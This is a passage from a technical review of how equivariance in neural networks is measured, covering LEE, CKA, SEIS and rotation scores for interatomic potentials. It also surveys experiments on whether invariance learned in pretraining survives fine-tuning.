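The share alone can mislead in a comparison over time. Suppose the correct output of x₁² + c·x₂² on the unit circle is 1. At c = 1.2, the averaged prediction is 1.1, so L_mean is 0.01, L_equiv is 0.005, and the share is one third. At c = 1.02, L_mean is 0.0001 and L_equiv is 0.00005, so the share is still one third, although the asymmetry is ten times smaller. The share can also change without a matching change in symmetry. In a network that predicts the forces on atoms, Shen and colleagues observed that the share rose from 0.1% to 0.3% during training because L_equiv levelled off while L_mean continued to fall.

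The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. Proteína, a network that generates protein backbones, turns random noise into a structure as a time variable t runs from 0 to 1. Vonessen and colleagues measured the spread of its normalised outputs and found that it was least equivariant at t = 0.5. Shen and colleagues argue that this measure reflects the difficulty of the task, which becomes easier as t approaches 1, as well as the lack of equivariance. The share of the loss due to lack of equivariance was highest at t = 0.9.

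### When the size of the output changes

LEE depends on the units of the output. Multiplying x₁² + c·x₂² by 10 at c = 1.02 raises LEE from 0.0002 to 0.02, the same value as at c = 1.2, although the function is just as symmetric relative to its size. Small outputs can also make a network look more symmetric than it is. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measure the square root of the spread around the averaged prediction. In one of their networks, this error rose during training for part of the predicted stress in a material. The untrained network's predictions had been close to zero, and an output of zero is trivially invariant.

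Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, found that LEE varied considerably with output scale in networks that separate a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. The transformation in their case was a change in the sampling frequency of the audio. They therefore used

average of log₁₀(‖Lf(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖).

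This normalised score was still misleading when Imamura and colleagues calculated it for the whole network. They trained networks at 32 kHz with ten initial filter widths and four random seeds for each, then tested them at 8 and 16 kHz. Networks that lost more quality at the new frequencies tended to have lower error scores. When the researchers measured only the component that assigns parts of the sound to their sources, networks with higher error tended to lose more quality, as they should. A single score for the whole network can therefore hide a change in the part that matters most for the task.

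### Features that transform in an unknown way

LEE and the sampled test both require ρ₂, the representation on the output. The task determines it for the final output, but nobody specifies how hidden features should transform in an ordinary network, so the tester has to guess.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* shows the effect a wrong guess can have. It compares four networks on two-dimensional point clouds, dividing the size of the Lie derivative by the size of the features. The last column gives the paper's proposed measure, for which 0 is consistent with exact equivariance.

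| Network | Normalised Lie derivative | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in rotational symmetry | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The normalised Lie derivative ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. A simple example suggests why the equivariant network's score is so close to 1. The function f(x) = x is perfectly equivariant, but if the test assumes that its output should not change, the Lie derivative is (−x₂, x₁). This has the same length as x, so the normalised score is 1. The untrained network scores well because its features are nearly constant. They respond to the input over 700 times more weakly than those of the other networks, and dividing by their size does not correct for this.

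CKA, or centred kernel alignment, avoids the guess by comparing relations between inputs. For n inputs, it lists the inner products between all pairs of feature vectors in an n × n table and centres the table, giving K. The transformed inputs give a second table, K′. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two:

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖·‖K′‖).

If the transformation multiplies every feature vector by the same rotation matrix, the inner products stay the same and CKA is 1, whatever the matrix. A value below 1 therefore rules out this kind of equivariance, although a value of 1 does not prove it. CKA is also not very sensitive to aliasing. For rotations that require interpolation, a direct measure of the error was roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than 1 − CKA.

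*SEIS* tries to separate features that have merely moved from features that have lost information. It treats the positions in a feature map as variables and each combination of image and channel as an observation. After discarding minor variation, it searches for a weighting w_i of the positions in the original features and a weighting v_i in the transformed ones that give the most strongly correlated sums. With ρ_i for these correlations, the two scores are

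S_equiv = average of ρ_i
S_inv = average of ρ_i·|cos(w_i, v_i)|.

Moving a pattern to new positions keeps the correlations high but changes the weightings. In a test with artificially transformed features, S_equiv stayed above 0.85 under shifts, rotations and scaling, while S_inv fell sharply. Unrelated random features scored near zero on both. SEIS captures only linear relations and tracks positions, not channels. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that when a rotation also mixes channels, as in many networks with built-in symmetry, SEIS scores the information as destroyed.

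Domina and colleagues instead split the squared size of a feature by how its parts behave under rotation. One part stays the same, another turns like an arrow, and others vary faster. For x₁² + 1.2·x₂² on the unit circle, the unchanging part accounts for 99.6% and a part that repeats twice per turn for 0.4%. Calculating these shares, which they call character projections, requires no assumption about how the feature should behave, but the results have to be compared with a baseline because the outputs of an untrained network were already strongly biased towards the unchanging part.

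### What a before-and-after test needs

A test of transfer should apply the same transformations, with the same interpolation, before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise the second score may include errors that the first doesn't. Applying the transformations to raw images, with no network, shows how large these errors are. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, the raw-pixel value of 1 − CKA was exactly zero at quarter-turns and about 0.0001 at the other multiples of 22.5 degrees.

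To tell whether fine-tuning changed a network's sensitivity to transformations, researchers need to measure it before and after fine-tuning on both the source data, from the first task, and the target data, from the new one. Speicher and colleagues found that networks trained on transformed photographs of objects had an average sensitivity to those transformations of 0.14 on similar images and 0.57 on random patterns, with no further training. Someone who measured 0.14 on source data before fine-tuning and 0.57 on target data afterwards might blame fine-tuning for a difference that comes entirely from the data.

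The scores should also account for changes in feature scale. Dividing by the typical distance between the features of different inputs is safer than dividing by the size of the features, because it also shows when features have become nearly constant.

Features and outputs need separate scores because either can be symmetric without the other. After 50,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for only 5–10% of the loss of VoxMol, a network that removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. But Shen and colleagues found that its hidden features were neither equivariant nor invariant. The features of one molecule in two orientations had a cosine similarity of 0.64, barely above the 0.58 for different molecules. These similarities would give an invariance of about 0.14 by Biscione and Bowers's formula.

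The pretrained network has no output for the new task, but training a new output layer on its frozen features provides one for the comparison. Accuracy on the new task cannot replace these scores, because it also depends on how well the network learned the new classes. Speicher and colleagues judged full fine-tuning mainly by accuracy. Biscione and Bowers warn that accuracy at new positions after fine-tuning can underestimate the invariance a network acquired in pretraining.

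Finally, interpreting the scores requires two control networks. The first is an untrained network of the same design, which shows how much symmetry comes from the architecture alone. *REViT-v2* (2026), for example, measures the equivariance error of a randomly initialised Transformer after its first layer and just before its classifier. The second is a network pretrained without augmentation and then fine-tuned in the same way. Suppose augmented pretraining gives a sensitivity of 0.15 on the target data, and fine-tuning leaves it at 0.15. If the control falls from 0.40 to 0.15 during the same fine-tuning, the new data were enough to teach the symmetry, and the first network's score is no evidence that its original symmetry survived. If the control stays near 0.40, the symmetry almost certainly came from pretraining.

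## How closely trained networks match built-in symmetry before any transfer

Fine-tuning can only destroy a symmetry that the network had already learned. When researchers report that an unrestricted network matches an equivariant one, they may mean that it is equally accurate, that its outputs change little on average when the input is transformed, or that its outputs transform exactly as they should. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a network can reach the same accuracy by being better at some other part of the task, and the average change can be small even when the outputs for a few inputs change a lot.

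### Accuracy on rotated digits

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues compared the accuracy of a vision Transformer with that of networks designed for rotational symmetry, using the rotated handwritten digits on which Cohen and Welling had tested group convolution. The Transformer had learned to fill in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, and they fine-tuned it for 100 epochs on digits rotated by random angles.

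| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Group convolution (G-CNN) | 2.28% |
| H-Net | 1.69% |
| ORN | 1.54% |
| TI-Pooling | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned Transformer, no built-in rotation | 1.14% |
| RotEqNet | 1.09% |
| E(2)-CNN | 0.68% |

The Transformer made half as many errors as the first group-convolutional network, but about 1.7 times as many as the best equivariant one. It was also pretrained at large scale, so the table does not isolate the effect of learning rotations from data.

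Because the test digits have random orientations, the error rate limits how often rotation can change the network's label. A digit and a randomly rotated copy are each misclassified at most 1.14% of the time on average, so the network labels both correctly, and therefore identically, in at least 97.7% of cases. Individual digits can still have labels that depend on orientation. Accuracy on upright photographs doesn't provide even this weak guarantee, because a classifier can be accurate on them without ever seeing a rotated image.

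The network learned these rotations from the new task's data during fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that a pretrained Transformer can acquire a symmetry, but not whether it would keep one it already had.

### Accuracy as data and compute grow

A common argument for unrestricted networks is that built-in symmetry helps only when data or computing power is scarce. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated collisions between rigid objects. Each scene contained 3 to 10 objects, whose surfaces consisted of 5,470 small faces on average. The network had to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at the two previous moments. The direction of gravity was part of the input and rotated with the scene, so the task was exactly symmetric under rotations, shifts and reflections.

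The study compared a standard Transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. Both models treated the faces alike regardless of order and moved each object as a rigid body, so the comparison concerns only spatial symmetries.

The data experiment used a fixed training budget of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens (one per face) from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant network did better throughout, with the widest lead when data was scarce. Augmentation closed that gap when the standard network passed through the small dataset thousands of times, with new random transformations each time. When the network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still had the lower loss.

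In the compute experiment, data were effectively unlimited and the budget C ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The best achievable losses followed two power laws:

standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

By these formulas, the standard network's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest compute budget and 1.8 times at the largest. If both trends continued, the curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the gap is closing.

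According to its own formula, the standard network would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The equivariant network's advantage could largely disappear in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and two networks with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant network ran less efficiently on their hardware because it uses many small operations. They also studied only one task and two network designs, so the factor of two is not a general constant.

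### Average symmetry error in image classifiers

Gruver and colleagues measured symmetry error itself, rather than accuracy, in 410 pretrained image classifiers, using the Lie derivative for small shifts, rotations and shears. The classifiers included convolutional networks, vision Transformers and networks that combine image patches through fully connected layers.

More accurate classifiers had lower symmetry error. At equal accuracy, the survey found no significant difference between the convolutional networks and the other networks, even for shifts, the symmetry that convolution is supposed to provide. The likely reason is aliasing, which affects all these designs.

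Gruver and colleagues also found that adding Zhang's blurring layers to a ResNet-50 reduced the error, but that larger networks, more training data and newer training methods generally reduced it more. For ResNeXt-50, a similar network, an improved training recipe reduced the error about as much as blurring did. Much of that recipe's benefit came from blending images together or pasting pieces of one into another, neither of which is obviously related to shifts. However, the survey is observational, and the most accurate classifiers also tended to differ in size, data and training, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these produced the symmetry.

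Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) had reached a similar view in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, using a ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer. By a measure similar to Speicher and colleagues' sensitivity ratio, training made both networks more invariant to shifts, and the Transformer ended up slightly more invariant than the ResNet. Standard augmentation added only a little to the invariance the networks learned from the photographs alone. Augmenting with shifts alone still raised the ResNet's accuracy from 63.5% to 69.1%, so its convolutions had not made shift augmentation redundant.

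Training reduced invariance to rotation in the same experiment. Photographs are mostly upright, so a classifier may do better by using orientation as a clue. The reduction does not contradict the 410-classifier survey, which compared trained networks with one another under tiny rotations. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and used large rotations too.

Newer and much larger vision models are also sensitive to large rotations. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of original and rotated images in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the vision component of Qwen2.5-VL. In all four models, similarity fell as the angle increased, most steeply in DINOv2. The shared decline is more informative than the ranking of the models, because they differ in how similar their features are even for unrelated images.

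Symmetry error also depends on the images used to measure it. Gruver and colleagues found that it was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The increases were similar for convolutional networks and Transformers. Engineers often fine-tune ImageNet models for medical images like these, so even before fine-tuning, a model can be less symmetric on its new task than its ImageNet score suggests.

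### How quickly molecular networks learn rotation

For molecules, orientation carries no information about the answer, so the case for learning rotational symmetry fully is stronger. Shen and colleagues followed three unrestricted networks (the force predictor EScAIP, the protein generator Proteína and the molecule denoiser VoxMol) through training and measured the share of the held-out loss due to imperfect rotational symmetry.

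In all three, the share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. VoxMol's started at about 80%. EScAIP's fell to 0.1% a quarter of the way through its first pass over 950,000 examples. The share fell at about the same number of steps in networks with 1 million to 400 million weights and across very different dataset sizes.

The 2% figure was an early low point, and VoxMol's share later rose to the 5–10% mentioned earlier. After a million steps, Proteína's share ranged from 0.04% when its input was pure noise to about 6% when the protein was nearly complete. With only 500 or 5,000 training examples, which are common sizes for fine-tuning datasets, EScAIP's symmetry error itself increased as training continued. Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to overfitting.

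Shen and colleagues attribute the rapid early progress to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the most sharply curved directions, which makes it slow along the flattest ones. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, and a high value means slow learning. They measured it over part of each network's weights after 500 steps. It was about 1,000 times lower for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest in EScAIP, about 100 times lower in Proteína and about 10 times lower in VoxMol.

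EScAIP had an unusually easy symmetry to learn. Its internal features are rotation-invariant by design, and only the final layer can break the symmetry. That layer uses separate weight vectors w_x, w_y and w_z for the three components of a force, and the output is equivariant when they are equal. Let D be the combined distance of the three vectors from their average. Shen and colleagues prove that, with the other weights fixed,

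λ_min·D² ≤ L_equiv ≤ λ_max·D²

for positive constants λ_min and λ_max. If each vector had a single entry, moving from (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) to (1.01, 1.00, 0.99) would reduce D² from 0.02 to 0.0002, and both bounds would fall a hundredfold.

A network without this special structure can produce nearly symmetric outputs without having symmetric weights. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained an ordinary Transformer on three-dimensional shapes, with 16 randomly transformed copies of each, and its equivariance error was fairly low. But one matrix in its first attention layer did not commute with all rotations and reflections. The network had apparently learned the symmetry for the inputs it received without moving all its weights into the equivariant subspace E.

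A share of 2% means that averaging the network's predictions over all orientations would lower its loss by 2%. An equivariant network trained from the start could differ by more than that, because building in the symmetry also changes what the network can represent and how it learns. This can reduce the remaining 98% of the loss as well, or increase it if the equivariant network is harder to train. A small symmetry share is therefore compatible with the twofold difference in loss that Brehmer and colleagues found on a different task. Shen and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between the symmetry penalty and speed, and cite reports that equivariant networks can run 10 to 100 times slower.

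### A stricter test of 64 interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, and a simulation uses those forces to move the atoms. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (October 2026) tested 64 pretrained potentials. The tests require no reference calculations because they check properties that every correct potential must have.

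For rotation, they took a 13-atom cluster of a single element, turned it in eight random ways and recorded two average discrepancies. One, d_E, is the change in the predicted energy. The other, d_F, is the difference between the forces on the turned cluster and the turned forces of the original. General scores in the test suite have the form exp(−d/λ), where d is the deviation from the exact answer and λ sets how strict the test is. The rotation score is

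S = exp[−(d_E / 1 meV + d_F / 1 meV/Å)],

where 1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy, and Å stands for ångström. Perfect symmetry scores 1. If the two terms in the inner bracket add up to 0.02, the score is 0.98; if they add up to 1, it is 0.37, and at 10 it is 0.00005. Hänseroth and Dreßler averaged the results over ten elements.

| Potentials | Rotation score |
|---|---|
| MACE, GRACE, NEP, NequIP, Allegro and SevenNet families | above 0.98, mostly 1.000 |
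| MatterSim (two sizes) | 0.90 and 0.82 |
| UMA, and DPA-4 versions trained on the OMol dataset | 0.65–0.91 |
| EquiformerV2 (two versions) | 0.05 and 0.02 |
| PET, ORB and AllScAIP families | about 0 |

The families in the first row have rotational symmetry built in, while those in the last row must learn it. All 64 potentials nevertheless have small reported errors in energy and force on their usual test data.

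The same network can have a rotation score near zero and a small loss penalty. Suppose a potential's typical force error is 50 meV/Å, and its predicted forces for two random orientations differ by 10 meV/Å after being rotated back. The mean squared difference between two orientations is twice the spread around their average, so asymmetry accounts for 10²/2 = 50 of the total squared error of 50² = 2,500, or 2%. Yet the rotation score is at most exp(−10), which rounds to 0.000, because it compares the asymmetry with a fixed and very small tolerance rather than with the network's total error.

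The score also saturates, so force discrepancies of 10 and 100 meV/Å both appear as 0.000, and the table cannot show whether PET is close to symmetric or far from it. The test clusters may also differ from many of the networks' training data, and symmetry learned from data tends to be weaker on such inputs.

Rounding accounts for some of the lower scores. Fifty of the potentials ran in single precision, with about seven significant digits, and the most sensitive tests penalise the resulting errors. But NequIP was among these fifty and its versions scored 0.997, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain a score of zero. EquiformerV2 scored almost as low as the unrestricted networks even though its designers intended it to be equivariant, so the label "equivariant" does not guarantee a high score.

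Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest training the unrestricted potentials on rotated copies of the data. PET already learns rotational symmetry this way, so for PET at least, the score reflects the error that remains after augmentation.

A separate test of mirror reflections used a crystal whose mirror planes force one component of the stress to be zero, although rotations alone would allow it to be nonzero. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotation and 0.035 for reflection, and one version of eSEN scored almost the same, 0.977 and 0.035. Such networks still have to learn reflections from data.

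### Errors that an average can hide

In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026), PET's developers Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues examined how much its remaining asymmetry matters in use. They trained PET networks to predict several molecular properties that change with orientation, and separated the error of the orientation-averaged prediction from the spread of predictions around that average. Both generally fell as the networks grew from 2.8 million weights to as many as 64.9 million.

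The spread's share of the total error depended on how the predicted property changes under rotation. For a molecule's dipole, which turns like an arrow, the share was small. To describe the density of electrons around an atom, the network must also predict components that vary much faster as the molecule turns. For the two fastest-varying kinds, even in the largest network, the spread was at least half as large as the error of the averaged prediction, which makes it at least 20% of the total squared error. Domina and colleagues found that PET's internal features consist mainly of slowly varying parts, even though the network can represent faster ones, and they offer this as a possible reason.

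Abbott and colleagues then used the networks to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules, which show how each molecule absorbs or scatters light as it vibrates. The average score was at least 0.994, where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference calculation. But for one molecule, 2,3,5,6-tetrafluoroaniline, the Raman score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending only on its orientation.

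Averaging that prediction over all orientations removed the asymmetry but brought the spectrum no closer to the reference. Most of the poorly predicted molecules contained structures that were rare in the training data, and their predicted spectra depended much more on orientation than those of the well-predicted molecules. Abbott and colleagues therefore think the asymmetry probably reflects gaps in what the network has learned. If so, a network that looks almost perfectly symmetric on its original data may be noticeably less symmetric on the unfamiliar molecules of a new task.

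## What transfer does to learned invariance: the experiments

Transfer can weaken a learned invariance by changing the data, the output layer or all the weights. Many experiments change several of these at once, so the evidence is easier to interpret when sorted by how much of the network changed.

### New images, unchanged weights

Speicher and colleagues made their images by pasting a photographed object, such as a banana or a sock, onto a nature scene. Each object was its own class, and images within a class differed only in the background and in how the object was transformed. The 18 kinds of transformation included rotation, shifts, changes of hue, and blur. They trained a separate ResNet-18 for each kind, and trained control networks on untransformed objects. They then measured the sensitivity ratio of the features just before the classifier, where a lower ratio means more invariance.

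| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without any | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.39 | 64% |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 | 16% |
| Random pixel patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 | 16% |

Changing the objects removed almost none of the benefit, but most of it disappeared on CIFAR-10 and on random patterns. Speicher and colleagues describe the invariance that carries over as medium to high, which seems generous for these two rows. The difference of 0.07 on CIFAR-10 is also small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.2. However, three other architectures also showed reductions on CIFAR-10, of 16% for DenseNet-121, 25% for a vision Transformer and 33% for VGG-11.

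In the reverse experiment, networks trained only on random patterns. Their sensitivity rose from 0.12 on the training patterns to 0.44 on new ones, which means that much of the invariance was tied to those particular patterns. Yet their sensitivity on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, about the same as that of the networks trained on photographed objects. Some of the invariance that carries over to real photographs therefore seems not to depend on what the training images showed.

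Invariance can also fail to carry over between the classes of a single dataset. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, trained classifiers on Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. They removed images until the largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had 5, then rotated each remaining image once by a random angle. In two other versions, they varied the background brightness or the stroke thickness instead. None of these changes affects which character an image shows, so a network could in principle learn the invariance from the large classes and apply it to the small ones.

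To measure invariance, they compared the class probabilities p for a test image x with those for a transformed copy x′:

eKLD = average of Σ_j p_j(x) log[p_j(x) / p_j(x′)].

The sum runs over the classes j, and a value of 0 means that the transformation doesn't change the predicted probabilities. If a network with two classes gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) for the copy, that pair contributes about 0.23.

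Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 random choices of which classes were large. For all three kinds of variation, the networks were much less invariant on the small classes. Showing the small classes more often late in training helped, but a clear gap remained. This makes sense because repeating five rotated images doesn't add new angles.

The small classes had fewer original characters as well as fewer rotations, so either could have caused the gap. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues gave every class five originals and enlarged some classes only by adding more transformed copies. The trend was the same, so the gap depended mainly on how many transformed versions of a class the network was trained on.

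The dataset as a whole contained enough information to do better. Zhou and colleagues trained a second network, without class labels, to imitate the variation between images, and used it to generate extra training examples. For stroke thickness, this raised the accuracy averaged over classes from 39.5% to 49.2%. Augmentation with the true transformation reached 53.6%. They did not try to learn rotation this way, and the method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a much larger collection of species photographs.

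These results seem to conflict with Speicher and colleagues' experiment, in which invariance carried over almost perfectly to new objects. This may partly be because they measured features, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured final probabilities. The features of a rare character could be fairly invariant while the output weights for its class, fitted to five images, still respond to the remaining variation. Probabilities may also shift more easily when the network is unsure of its answer, as it often is for rare classes.

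Biscione and Bowers found a more extreme failure with handwritten letters. They trained VGG16 on the letters A to Y at all positions on a canvas, and on Z only in the upper right quarter. The network never recognised a Z anywhere else, even though it could have learned from the other 25 letters that position is irrelevant. However, no letter outside the upper right quarter was ever a Z during training, so the network could treat those positions as evidence against Z.

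### A new output layer on frozen features

In a second set of experiments, Speicher and colleagues froze pretrained networks and trained only a new linear output layer. In each pair of networks, one had been pretrained on the same three kinds of transformation that the target task contained, and the other on three different kinds. In the basic set-up, the target task was to classify 30 objects that were not in either network's pretraining data.

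Both networks did about equally well in pretraining, but the one with matching transformations was much more accurate on the target task. This gap was larger than the differences from switching among the five architectures or varying the number of pretraining images between 1,000 and 500,000. In a repeat of the test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that used the transformations as augmentation, matching them mostly raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a network pretrained with mismatched transformations needed roughly 20 times as many pretraining samples to make up the difference.

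They then varied how many of the target task's transformations the pretraining had covered, using nested sets of one to eight transformations. Networks that had seen all the required transformations reached almost 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly if even a few were missing. Seeing additional transformations did no harm, although invariance to something the new task depends on is harmful.

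Learned invariance is evidently useful after this kind of transfer, but the experiment does not establish whether the new network's outputs stay invariant. The new output layer was trained on transformed images, so it could have learned to suppress any variation left in the frozen features. An engineer who has only upright images cannot train the output layer this way. An experiment for that case would train the output layer on untransformed images and test it on transformed ones.

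### Fine-tuning every weight at one position

Biscione and Bowers ran a test of this kind for shifts, with all the weights free to change. Each image was a black canvas 224 pixels wide with a single object 50 pixels wide. The object could appear anywhere in the fully translated version of a dataset, but was always halfway up the left-hand edge in the one-location version.

They used five datasets of ten classes each:

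- ShapeNet, computer-rendered three-dimensional objects seen from many angles;
- FashionMNIST, pictures of clothing;
- KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters;
- MNIST, handwritten digits;
- LEEK10, which has just one image per class.

In the main experiment, Biscione and Bowers trained a network on a fully translated dataset, fine-tuned it on a one-location dataset, and tested it on the fine-tuning objects across the whole canvas. They ran every pair of datasets three times on each network, using AlexNet, ResNet-50, and VGG16 with and without batch normalisation. In almost all cases, the network classified at least 95% of the images correctly at the end of each training stage. Because the test reused the fine-tuning objects, errors elsewhere on the canvas were due to position and not to unfamiliar objects.

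Convolution alone does not make these networks invariant to such large shifts. When Biscione and Bowers trained AlexNet and the plain VGG16 from scratch at one location, both performed at chance on the full canvas. For these two networks, any success at other positions after fine-tuning must therefore come from pretraining.

The fine-tuned networks were far above chance in most combinations, but the result depended on the two datasets. Networks pretrained on a harder dataset kept most of their invariance when fine-tuned on an easier one, but transfer in the opposite direction often failed. Pretraining on MNIST was enough for LEEK10 and, to a lesser degree, for KMNIST, but not for FashionMNIST or ShapeNet. Pretraining on LEEK10 gave poor results on all the other datasets.

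Even fine-tuning on the same dataset could reduce translation invariance. After training on ShapeNet objects at all positions, the networks were at least 95% accurate. Biscione and Bowers then fine-tuned them on ShapeNet objects at a single location, and accuracy over the full canvas fell to 79.56%. The same happened, to some extent, with FashionMNIST. Only the range of positions in the data changed between the two stages.

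Accuracy can fall for reasons other than a loss of invariance, so Biscione and Bowers also applied their invariance metric, which is 1 for full invariance, to the layer before the output.

| Stage | Invariance metric |
|---|---|
| Untrained | below 0.2 in almost all cases |
| After fully translated training, on the same dataset | near 1 |
| After fully translated training, on other datasets | 0.83 ± 0.1 |
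| After fine-tuning at one location | lower on average |

The third row, for new data with unchanged weights, matches Speicher and colleagues' result for new objects. The networks' learned invariance held for classes they had never seen, even after pretraining on simple images. The drop in the last row came with fine-tuning. Networks pretrained on the more complex datasets mostly kept their invariance high, while those pretrained on simple ones lost more when the new data were complex.

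*Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020) had earlier found the same pattern in VGG16, the only network it studied. After pretraining, the features of an object and its shifted copy were highly similar for all the datasets tested. Fine-tuning on the more complex datasets reduced this similarity to the level of an untrained network. The evidence is weaker because the study used plain cosine similarity, without the later metric's correction for collapsed features.

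In some cases nearly all of the invariance survived. After pretraining on handwritten EMNIST letters translated across the whole canvas and fine-tuning on MNIST digits at one location, VGG16 classified digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet also worked fairly well, with VGG16 reaching 84% on EMNIST letters after fine-tuning at one location. Without pretraining it reached 5%, close to the chance level of 3.8%. Biscione and Bowers attribute the ImageNet result to random cropping, an augmentation that shifts the objects in the photographs.

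Two further experiments help identify what the networks carried over from pretraining. In one, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and pretrained VGG16 on 18 letters, so that letters appeared in every area but each letter appeared in only one. After fine-tuning on digits at one location, the network failed to recognise them elsewhere, so pretraining on objects in all parts of the canvas was not enough to make it invariant to the digits' location.

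In the other experiment, pretraining left the upper right quarter of the canvas empty. After fine-tuning on a different dataset, the network recognised digits throughout the area that pretraining had covered, but only some of those in the quarter it had left empty. Fine-tuning did not fully remove the limits of the invariance learned in pretraining.

### Forgetting or a learned position bias

Biscione and Bowers attribute the losses mainly to catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites weights that an earlier ability depended on. A harder dataset requires more weights to change, so it should cause larger losses. This fits the general pattern across pairs of datasets and the mild effect of moving from letters to digits.

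Overwriting explains the ShapeNet result less well. A network that already classifies these objects at all positions has little left to learn from seeing them at one position, so fine-tuning should have overwritten little. Biscione and Bowers suggest that in this case the network may have learned to ignore the parts of the canvas where no objects appeared during fine-tuning.

A bias of that sort cannot be the full explanation either, because fine-tuning on MNIST left the same areas empty, yet the network pretrained on EMNIST still recognised digits there. The two explanations may describe the same process, since a loss computed at one location does not penalise mistakes anywhere else, as the two-weight example showed. How far the weights drift would then depend on how much error remains. ShapeNet has the most varied images of the five datasets, so even a network that was 95% accurate could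 probably still reduce its error by specialising in one position.

Biscione and Bowers argue that only interference can explain the fall in the invariance metric, but this seems too strong, because a position bias can also lower it. Suppose a fine-tuned network responds only to the left-hand edge of the canvas. Any object shifted away from that edge then gives nearly the same features as an empty canvas. An object and its shifted copy would be about as similar as two different objects at those positions, so the metric would be close to 0.

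The size of the loss may also depend on how the networks were fine-tuned. Biscione and Bowers report fine-tuning with Adam at a fixed learning rate of 0.001, a common setting for training from scratch, and a lower rate might have preserved more of the invariance. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can destroy a learned invariance, but they are not good evidence of how much it destroys in general.

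### Fine-tuning on data that contain the transformations

After training the new output layer, Speicher and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of their networks for another 50 epochs, using either 200 or 2,000 images from the target task. With 200 images, the networks pretrained on the matching transformations were still clearly more accurate than those pretrained on different ones. With 2,000 images their advantage shrank, but they still did at least as well. Results were similar in experiments with 1% and 10% of the CIFAR training images.

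This setup is sometimes more realistic than Biscione and Bowers's, but the target images contained the transformations to which the networks needed to be invariant. Fine-tuning could therefore maintain the invariance in one group of networks and teach it to the other. The experiment measures how quickly a network can acquire an invariance it lacks, not whether it loses one when fine-tuning omits the transformations. Speicher and colleagues also reported accuracy rather than sensitivity, so these results do not show how much the invariance of the features changed.

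In these experiments, a couple of hundred transformed images were too few to make up for the wrong pretraining, while a couple of thousand were nearly enough for simple 32-pixel pictures. Many fine-tuning datasets fall in this range, so the outcome may vary a good deal from task to task.

### A fine-tuned potential whose symmetry survived

Hänseroth and Dreßler took measurements before and after full fine-tuning of MACE-MP-0 (small), an interatomic potential with built-in rotational symmetry. They fine-tuned it on 572 configurations of a single material, the layered crystal molybdenum disulfide with some sulfur atoms missing. They wanted to predict how much energy a sulfur vacancy needs to jump to a neighbouring site.

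Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned the potential in three ways: with all the weights free, with LoRA, and with replay. In replay, they trained it on the new data and part of the original data at the same time, with a separate output for each. They tested each version on 200 held-out configurations, their suite of 14 physical checks, and a simulation of a different crystal made of rings of eight sulfur atoms.

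| | Original | All weights free | LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force error, fine-tuning material (eV/Å) | 0.252 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.151 |
| Force error, sulfur crystal (eV/Å) | 0.175 | 0.501 | 0.791 | 0.578 |
| Rotation score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mirror-reflection score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Three-atom score | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Overall score | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
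| 10,000-step simulation of the sulfur crystal | completed | failed at step 140 | completed | completed |

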